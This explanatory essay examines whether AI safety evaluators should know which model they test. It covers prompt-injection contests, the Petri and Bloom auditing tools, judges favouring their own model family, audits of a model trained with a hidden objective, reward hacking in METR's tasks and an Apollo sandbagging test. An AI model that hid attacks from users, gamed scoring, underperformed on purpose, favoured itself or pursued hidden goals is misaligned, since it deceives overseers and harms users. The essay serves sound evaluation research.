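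Dziemian and colleagues explain how a later Gray Swan contest hid the models' names. Its 464 participants planted malicious instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, they had to make the agent carry out the instructions without revealing this to its user. Each participant saw the 13 models under a different random set of code names, listed alphabetically. The website preselected the first model on the list, so participants who never changed this setting attacked a random model. Because the code names differed, a tip such as "try Model K" would also be useless to other participants.

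The blinding was meant to reduce selection bias, which can distort the main measure in these contests, the *attack success rate*. This is the share of attempts that succeed, and it depends partly on who makes them. Suppose two models are equally secure, and skilled attackers succeed in 4% of their attempts on either model while beginners succeed in 1%. If a famous name attracts skilled attackers, they might make 80% of the attempts on the famous model but only 20% of those on the obscure one. The famous model's rate would then be 3.4% and the obscure one's 1.6%, so the famous model would look about twice as vulnerable.

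When model names are hidden, skilled attackers have no reason to begin with a famous model. After a few attempts, though, they may notice that one code-named model is easier to break, and in this contest they could switch models whenever they liked. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 of the 464 participants. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear correlation between a model's success rate and its number of attackers, but that number doesn't measure the attackers' skill, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

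Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attacker skill explained the entire gap, Gemini's attackers would have to be, on average, about 17 times as successful as Claude's against the same model. That seems unlikely when nobody saw the models' names, so much of the gap probably reflects a difference between the models. A much smaller difference in skill could reverse the order of two models with similar rates.

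The timing of attacks can also make a comparison unfair, even when names are hidden. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. The likely reason is that attackers had already spent weeks practising on the other models.

The contest is now a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026. It also describes a separate three-week contest in which people attack agents inside production "harnesses", the software that surrounds a model in a real product. Hiding a model's name will be harder there, because the product's tools and interface may identify the developer. Dziemian and colleagues describe the anonymous design only for the contest they analysed, so later rounds may not all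 have used it.

### Automated probing and grading

Much of the grading in these contests left little room for a model's name to influence it. In 39 of the 41 scenarios in the contest Dziemian and colleagues analysed, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for example by looking for a particular command. Grading involved more discretion in the 34 scenarios where a language model scored the agent's final reply, usually for how well it concealed the attack.

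Tests of a model's general behaviour rarely have such a clear criterion. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, an "auditor" model plays the user and simulates any software the tested model tries to use. A second model, the judge, then scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as deception and self-preservation. One of these is "misaligned behavior", a deliberately broad category that Anthropic calls inherently subjective. Knowing who developed the tested model could easily tip a borderline score in this category. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) does not mention hiding the tested model's name from the auditor or the judge.

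Anthropic tried to reduce bias by using several judges. It ran Petri on 14 models with the same 111 starting instructions, while GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took turns as auditor and judge. For each tested model, Anthropic averaged 2,775 scores from the 25 combinations of auditor and judge.

It found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini) as less misaligned than the other judges did, but agreed more closely with those judges on other companies' models. Even if GPT-5 saw the models' names, the names may not have caused this difference. In the clinical study by Ansari and colleagues, newer GPT models strongly favoured their own answers even with the names hidden.

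Averaging over five judges leaves a fifth of GPT-5's favouritism in the OpenAI models' scores. The usual remedy is to exclude judges from the tested model's own family, but here that would make Claude models look safer relative to OpenAI's, because o4-mini underrated concerning behaviour in general. With the two Claude judges excluded, o4-mini would contribute a third of each Claude model's score, but it would no longer judge OpenAI's models at all. To avoid this, an evaluator would have to drop o4-mini for every tested model or first correct for each judge's general leniency.

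A second Anthropic tool, Bloom, measures how often a model shows one particular behaviour. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used it to compare 16 models on four behaviours. For one of these, self-preferential bias, they deliberately told the evaluator models which model they were testing. The test might show a model several abstracts for a research paper, attribute one of them to that model, and ask it to choose the best. The judge has to know which abstract was supposedly the model's own, but it doesn't need the model's name, so the researchers could have told it that "option C belongs to the model under test" and kept the name hidden.

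When Claude Sonnet 4 had more time to reason in this test, it chose its own option less often. It more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, rather than choosing the other options more evenly. If other models do the same as judges, this could help explain why showing names slightly reduced self-preference in the clinical study.

Claude Opus 4.1 ran and judged all four of these comparisons, which included other Claude models. Its scores agreed better with the researchers' than any other judge's did on 40 transcripts (a correlation of 0.86). This is good evidence that Opus can recognise the behaviours, but it doesn't rule out favouritism towards its own family, because the correlation might hardly change if Opus took half a point off every Claude transcript. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Opus did well partly because they had refined the instructions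 in response to its mistakes.

In 2026, Anthropic handed the development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral. The tool's owner is now more independent, but a judge can still favour a developer. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the documentation for its version of Bloom, lists the main options for the auditor, including a limit on conversation length and a filter for unrealistic messages, but none of them hides the tested model's name.

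Much of the work on these tools has gone into keeping models from recognising that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures for this, and the third version has an add-on that can give the model the system prompt (its standing instructions) it would have in real use. This may make blind grading harder, because system prompts often state the model's name. Bloom can already hide part of a system prompt from the judge, and an evaluator could use the same technique to hide the name while keeping the test realistic.

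### People who grade

Hiding names from human graders is technically simple, and Anthropic seems to have done so in some of its early safety tests. *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (Anthropic, 2023) describes tests in which crowdworkers talk to two models and choose the more helpful or more harmless response from "Model A or B". In the harmlessness tests, Anthropic encouraged workers to provoke harmful answers, so the same person probed and graded the models. The description suggests that the workers didn't see the models' real names, but Anthropic doesn't say so. Because Anthropic was ranking its own models, a developer's reputation would have mattered less than in a comparison between companies, but a worker who knew which version was newer might still have expected it to be better.

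The 2025 Gray Swan contest also used human graders. AI systems made the first decision on each attack, and experts from the UK and US government institutes reviewed only the appeals that needed closer attention. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calls this process "impartial", but impartial graders can still know which model they are judging.

Some studies less directly about safety also hide names from human graders. OpenAI did this in GDPval, and Ozcan and Allaf did it for answers to orthodontic patients.

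Blinding has a different purpose in an *uplift* study, which compares people who have AI help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. If each participant writes a plan for a laboratory task, graders could score the plans without knowing which participants used AI. This would keep a grader who fears AI from rating plans as more dangerous because AI was used. But the study would not be a blind comparison of models if it tested only one, since everyone would know which model it was.

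### Audits with a planted objective

Anthropic also uses the word "blinded" in research on *alignment audits*, which investigate whether a model is pursuing a hidden objective. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a misaligned objective and then asked "blinded" teams to investigate it. According to a post of the same title about the work, three teams found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to expose the objective through conversation, and using sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into patterns that are easier to interpret.

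The researchers hid the model's objective from the teams to find out whether an audit could discover it. A team that already knew the objective could have reported it without showing that its methods worked. The teams examined only one model, so the exercise was not a blind comparison. Telling them the model's name would have done little harm unless the name revealed something about its training.

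In a follow-up that the post describes as "unblinded", the researchers examined eight auditing techniques. Knowing the objective makes it easier to check whether a technique points toward it, but can also make a faint clue look obvious. The follow-up is therefore weaker evidence of what an auditor would notice without knowing the objective.

Gupta and colleagues came closer to a blind comparison when they tested Bloom on models with planted quirks. They used a system prompt to give Claude Sonnet 4 one of ten quirks, such as flattering the user, and compared it with the same model without that instruction. If Sonnet 4 already had the quirk, they used Sonnet 3.7 instead. They hid the instruction from both the judge and the AI model running the conversations, so the judge had to rely on the conversation itself.

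Bloom clearly separated the quirky version from the normal one for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal version showed about as often as the quirky one. Blinding is useful here because a judge that could read "flatter the user" in the model's instructions would probably expect flattery and find more of it.

The judge may still have known that the model was Claude. Another AI model used the judge's scores and summaries to write a report on each set of conversations, and several of these reports call the tested model "Claude". Either the name appeared in the material or the model writing the report guessed it. Knowing the name couldn't have favoured either version in this experiment, since both were Claude, but it could matter in a comparison between Claude and a rival.

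### Interpreting and publishing the results

Evaluators could interpret scores without knowing which model produced them. If they agreed in advance that a failure rate above 10% was unacceptable, they could apply that limit to "Model K" before looking up its real name. This would stop them from excusing a bad result because they trusted the developer. The UK institute similarly describes deciding in advance which results would cross a danger threshold, but it doesn't require its staff to judge results without knowing the model's name.

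Anthropic knew which models it was judging when it interpreted Petri's results. It warned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores on behaviours such as self-preservation were probably slight underestimates, because the model could often tell when it was in a test. This warning went against Anthropic's interests, since lower scores were better. Anthropic also cautioned that results for GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2 were harder to interpret because both models often failed to use the simulated tools correctly. An analyst could have noticed the tool failures without knowing which models they were, but the warning about Sonnet 4.5 relied on Anthropic's earlier report about that model.

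The UK AI Security Institute does use code names, but to keep information from people outside the testing team. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes one for each main AI company and another for each round of testing before a model's release. Staff use them when they discuss the technical setup and the testing, so someone who saw a stray message wouldn't learn which company was about to release a model. The testers themselves know whose model they have, and the institute wants them to hold regular technical discussions with the model's developer before and during testing. The code names therefore don't prevent a label effect in the grading.

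Publishing results under code names would also come too late to change the scores. It could stop a company's reputation from affecting how readers interpret the results, but readers would no longer know which model to avoid. The DEF CON organisers released their data without the developers' names, so outsiders can study how people attack language models but can't easily check which developer's model failed most often. Gray Swan hid the models' names during the attacks in both of its contests, then published success rates under the real names. For the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, it also gave each partner company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full data to the UK and US institutes.

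Other evaluators do not attempt blinding. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, each knowing that it was testing a competitor. Anthropic used automated auditors to look for whistleblowing and for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. To make the grading blind, each company would have had to mix the competitor's transcripts with those of its own models and hide all the names. But both companies disclosed who had tested whom, so readers could account for the conflict of interest.

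The table summarises what evaluators hide at each step.

| Step | What evaluators hide in practice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | Not the name, but the UK institute approves its plans before it sets up the model | AI Security Institute |
| Probing, DEF CON 2023 | Developers' names in the data; no confirmation that they were hidden from attackers | OODA Loop |
| Probing, Gray Swan contest of 2025 | Models' names, from attackers | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* |
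| Probing, later Gray Swan contest | Models' names, with different code names for each attacker | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Automated grading, Petri | No mention of hiding names; Anthropic averages five judges | Anthropic |
| Automated grading, Bloom | Planted instructions in one experiment; the name is shown in the self-preference test | Gupta and colleagues |
| Human grading | Probably the names, when crowdworkers compared "Model A" and "Model B" | Anthropic |
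| Audit of a planted objective | The objective | Anthropic |
| Interpreting results | Nothing, in Petri's comparison of 14 models | Anthropic |
| Internal communication | Names of companies and testing rounds, for security | AI Security Institute |
| Publishing results | Nothing, in the later Gray Swan contest | Dziemian and colleagues |

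## What evaluators lose when they do not know the model

Evaluators often have a good reason to know which model they are testing. To find the worst a model can do, someone has to choose its tools and settings, and the best choice varies from model to model. Graders can usually work without knowing the model, so hiding its name does much more harm during setup than during grading.

### Bringing out a model's full capability

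An AI agent's harness gives the model its tools, tracks its earlier steps and controls whether it may retry a failed action. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that the right harness depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. To compare two models, the evaluator should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and give both models the same harness or set of harnesses. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, the evaluator should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably build for it. Blinding works well for comparing models but badly for testing dangerous capabilities, because evaluators can't tailor a set-up to a model they can't identify.

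Suppose a simulated attack on a company's network has 30 steps, all of which must succeed. Model A gets each step right 95% of the time, so in a simple harness without retries it completes the attack in about 21% of runs (0.95³⁰). With one retry per failed step, its chance of passing each step rises to 99.75%, and it completes the attack in 93% of runs. Model B gets each step right 97% of the time but repeats the same mistake when it retries, so it succeeds in about 40% of runs in either harness. An evaluator who used the simple harness for both would call B the more dangerous model and report less than a quarter of the success rate that an attacker with a better harness could get from A.

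A uniform harness with retries would have given the right answer here, but other models need different features. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattacks when the harness used *compaction*, which keeps important details available during a long task. An evaluator who left out compaction would have underestimated the model.

The token limit also affects measured performance. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound. Blind evaluators can avoid part of this problem by raising the limit for every model.

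OpenAI, which has an interest in how others test its models, asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. It also suggests the open-source Codex CLI as a possible common harness for comparing different companies' models. That suggestion deserves some caution because OpenAI has probably tuned its models to work well in Codex, and a competitor's model might do better in its own developer's tool. Evaluators could instead treat each combination of model and harness as a separate contestant. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex has its own entry on Arena's coding leaderboard.

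Attackers also need to build on the weaknesses they find. The UK institute discovered a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that worked across many forbidden requests. Its experts then used Codex to build a harness that kept the pattern in place across turns. They could have done this with a model identified only by a fixed code name, but not if every output had a new code, which is good practice when graders judge outputs.

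### Looking inside the model

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, object that outside evaluators mostly get *black-box* access, which lets them see only a model's inputs and outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some of the internals, such as the activity of artificial neurons, and *white-box* access covers everything. Between grey-box and white-box access, an evaluator might be able to run any analysis on the model without being able to copy its weights.

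Some dangers are hard to find from outputs alone. A model might have a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes it misbehave, and an evaluator who could only send prompts would have to find the phrase by luck. With access to gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input or the weights, the evaluator can look for unusual sensitivity to particular triggers. Tlaie and Farrell also want evaluators to see where the training data came from and to compare a model's safety before and after further training.

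They go too far in suggesting that access to a model's internals would reveal harmful capabilities regardless of how a company deploys it. They acknowledge that even developers have limited insight into how their models work inside. The internals give evaluators more evidence, but someone still has to interpret it.

Black-box testing is not the same as blind testing, because an evaluator with black-box access may still know which model they are testing. But it is hard to blind an evaluator who has deep access to a model. A specialist would recognize many models from the number of layers, the size of the weights or the tokenizer, and the training records would identify any model.

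### Following up a suspicious result

The research organisation METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those were excluded.

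The reviewers had to read the logs, but they may not have needed to know who made the model. Knowing the developer might have helped them decide where to look, for example if an earlier model from the same developer had exploited the scoring program in a particular way. But it might also have led them to search one model's logs more thoroughly than another's. Their correction cut the estimate by more than half, so uneven scrutiny could easily change a ranking.

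Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it understood that a high score might stop its release or lead to retraining that removed its abilities. The model still answered correctly. Apollo also read its reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate thinking, and in 52% of these samples found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed these signs and been too confident in the result.

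OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to such traces since GPT-5. A blind grader could also read them with the names removed. But if only one developer in a comparison supplied traces, their presence would reveal which model was which.

Many of OpenAI's recommendations are for access to a model's logs, settings and reasoning, and a key holder could share much of this without naming the model. People who design the harness or examine the model's internals lose the most from blinding.

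### Llama 4 on the arena

Graders who don't know which model they are judging can't check that it is the version the public will use. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, ranked second on Chatbot Arena. Some users were puzzled because the public version seemed worse than models ranked below it.

The version on the leaderboard was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the platform said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. The platform released more than 2,000 head-to-head results, added the public version and changed its rules.

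The voting may have been fair, but it measured a model the public did not have. Showing voters the name "Maverick" would not have helped, because most would have assumed it meant the public version. The platform's operators were better placed to compare the two versions.

A substitution like this could be worse in a safety test. A developer could submit a cautious version for grading and release one that refuses less, and no blind grader could tell. The key holder therefore has to verify the version. If the weights are public, the key holder can run the published files. For a closed model, a secure enclave like the one in Google DeepMind's pilot can record which software and weights ran in the test, but someone still has to confirm that the public service uses the same ones.

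An easier check is to repeat the test after release. Suppose a model fails on 10% of 200 requests in the blind comparison. If the released version fails on 20% of the same requests, the gap is almost three standard errors, which is good evidence that something changed. A rise to 13% could easily be due to chance, so the check would miss a substitution that changes the failure rate only slightly.

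### Private testing under code names

Meta had tested many models privately before the experimental Maverick appeared. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers collected 5,864 Chatbot Arena battles between January and March 2025. They found 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard before the release of Llama 4, with code names such as "kronus" and "spider", and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 private models on the main leaderboard and Amazon had 7. The platform did not require developers to publish every variant's score, so a company could test many and make only the best one public.

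The researchers asked each model "Who are you?", or a slightly longer version, to find out who owned it. They report tracing 64 private models to ten companies, although their list for the same ten companies adds up to 75, including the image models. Another 14 models gave no usable answer. The method isn't fully reliable, because some of the platform's own experimental systems gave ChatGPT as their answer, and the researchers had to assign those by their names instead.

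Publishing only the best variant inflates its score because each score contains some luck. If a developer tests *N* equally good variants with measured scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, then

E[max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)] > E[*s*₁]

whenever *N* is at least 2 and the scores vary at all. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and the best of 27 about 2.

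Blinding the voters can't prevent this, because the developer selects the variant after the votes are in. The same thing could happen in a safety test. If a developer tested ten variants on 200 requests each, and all ten had a true failure rate of 10%, the best one would typically appear to fail on only about 7%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for its simulation. In the main text, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, but in a summary of the same findings, testing 10 variants raises it by about 100. The two figures can't both be right for one simulation, since testing more variants should increase the gain.

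In its reply, Arena points out that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation, which determines the size of the gain. Arena estimates the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. Luck alone could plausibly produce that figure, because a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would score a little over two standard errors too high.

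But variants are rarely equally good. The researchers also submitted two different versions of Cohere's Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The margins of error overlap slightly, so part of the gap may be luck. Any real difference will remain as more votes come in. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good test should help developers find their best model.

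That defence works if the variant voters like best also serves users best. It is weaker for safety, since voters may prefer the variant that refuses fewer requests. Selecting from many variants could then produce a model that is fairly ranked but more dangerous than the ones the developer rejected.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants, and notes that no academic laboratory had a private model in the sample. Arena replies that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may submit as many variants as Arena's system can handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. But it also promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several variants, which suggests the earlier wording left some doubt. Eight of the paper's 13 researchers worked for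 Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

Private testing also gives developers data. When the researchers ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In another experiment, they trained a model on data that was 70% from the arena. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, was 49.9%, compared with 23.5% for a version trained without arena data. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain in live votes. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but a developer with more of the users' prompts probably still has some advantage.

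### The arena's current rules

Private testing has become routine. By May 2025 Arena had counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models. Its current rules still let a developer test several unreleased variants and withdraw any of them before that variant's test ends. But once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't stop the test, and it publishes the score.

If a developer releases a model after an anonymous test, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. This reduces the effect of luck but may not remove it. If Arena combined 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 new ones, about three-fifths of the gain from luck would remain. Developers can also keep their rejected variants' scores private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had urged Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of variants, suggesting a limit of three at a time.

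Arena has done more about the problem that Llama 4 exposed. In September 2025 the platform, then called LMArena, did not ask developers to confirm that the tested and released versions of a model were the same. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required developers to confirm in writing that any model joining the leaderboard through an early release on the site was identical to the one they intended to release. If Arena finds a difference, or the developer cuts off access within 30 days, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Arena doesn't explain how it would detect a difference, so the rule depends largely on the developer's honesty.

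### Dividing the roles

An evaluation can keep most of the benefits of both approaches if different people know different things.

| Role | Knows the model? | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Informed team | Yes | Builds the harness, probes the model, investigates odd results |
| Graders | No | Score the outputs or logs under code names |
| Key holder | Yes | Verifies the version, keeps the code list, passes messages between the other two |

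A grader who sees a suspicious log can still follow up by asking the key holder to have the same request run 20 more times on the model that produced it. The informed team runs the request, and the grader receives the new logs under new codes.

After the graders lock their scores, the evaluator publishes the models' names. Readers also need other details to use the results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends reporting the model's version, its settings, any system prompt and the evaluator's relationship to the developer.

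The informed team is the weak point because it determines which outputs there are to grade. If it stops testing a model early because it trusts it, the graders will accurately score a clean set of transcripts, but those transcripts may leave out failures that more testing would have found. The team should agree on how many hours and tokens to use on each model before it starts, and record what it uses. This will expose the most obvious differences in effort, though it won't guarantee equal skill or imagination. Using separate teams for testing and grading also takes more people than a small organisation may have.

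### Comparing refusals

If an evaluator is testing which of two models refuses harmful requests more reliably, and both get the same fixed requests and the same simple harness, knowing which model is which would help the team little. Graders should see pairs of answers with the refusals and warnings left in but the model names removed, because a developer's reputation could easily sway the verdict on a partial refusal.

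The key holder, who knows which model is which, does most of the remaining work, so blinding the graders loses almost nothing here. If a developer's public product includes a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests, the test has to include it, or the model will seem less safe than the product people use. An evaluator can compare the models without their filters, but should say so when reporting the result.

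### Testing for a dangerous capability

In a test of whether a model can break into a computer network, the most serious error is missing a capability the model has. Testers should therefore know exactly which model they are testing, get advice from its developer and build the strongest harness they can. Hiding the model's name from them would make the comparison look fairer, but they might then understate the danger.

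Much of the scoring needs no blinding because a program can check whether the model reached its target, but decisions that take judgement do need it. If reviewers may disqualify a success as reward hacking, as METR's did, they should work from logs without model names. When the evaluator is testing only one new model, the key holder can mix in logs from older ones. A log from Codex would suggest an OpenAI model, so the key holder may also have to convert the logs to a common format, keeping every action and result. Human graders who score written plans, such as instructions for a laboratory procedure, also use judgement, so they should not know which model wrote them.

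If each model had its own harness, the results compare combinations of model and harness, and OpenAI recommends labelling them that way. The team that knows which models it is testing can also run every model in one shared harness. This would give readers a controlled comparison alongside the estimate of what each model can do at its best.

### Auditing a model's alignment

An open-ended audit is the hardest of the three cases to blind, because the auditors don't know in advance what they are looking for and may use a clue in the training data to decide what to ask next. In Anthropic's exercise with a planted objective, some teams used methods that relied on the training data or the model's internals, which a blind auditor could hardly use. OpenAI doesn't settle in its guidance how outside evaluators should test for misalignment, and it says more work is needed on how the choice of harness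 affects such tests.

The auditors should know the model, but they shouldn't be the only ones who interpret their findings. When they think they have caught the model deceiving someone, they can give the key holder the full log around the incident. Separate graders then judge whether it was deception or a mistake, without knowing which model was involved or who flagged it. The key holder should mix in similar incidents from other models and ordinary logs that the auditors did not flag. If the graders find the flagged logs no more worrying than the ordinary ones, the auditors may have seen what they expected to see.

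Some evidence can't be judged blind. A training document may name the developer on every page, and a pattern in the model's internal activity means little to someone who doesn't know how the model works. Specialists who know the model will have to judge that evidence, and the evaluator should report their verdicts separately from the blind ones.

Even when graders are blind, incident counts are a poor basis for ranking models because they also depend on how long auditors spent on each model.
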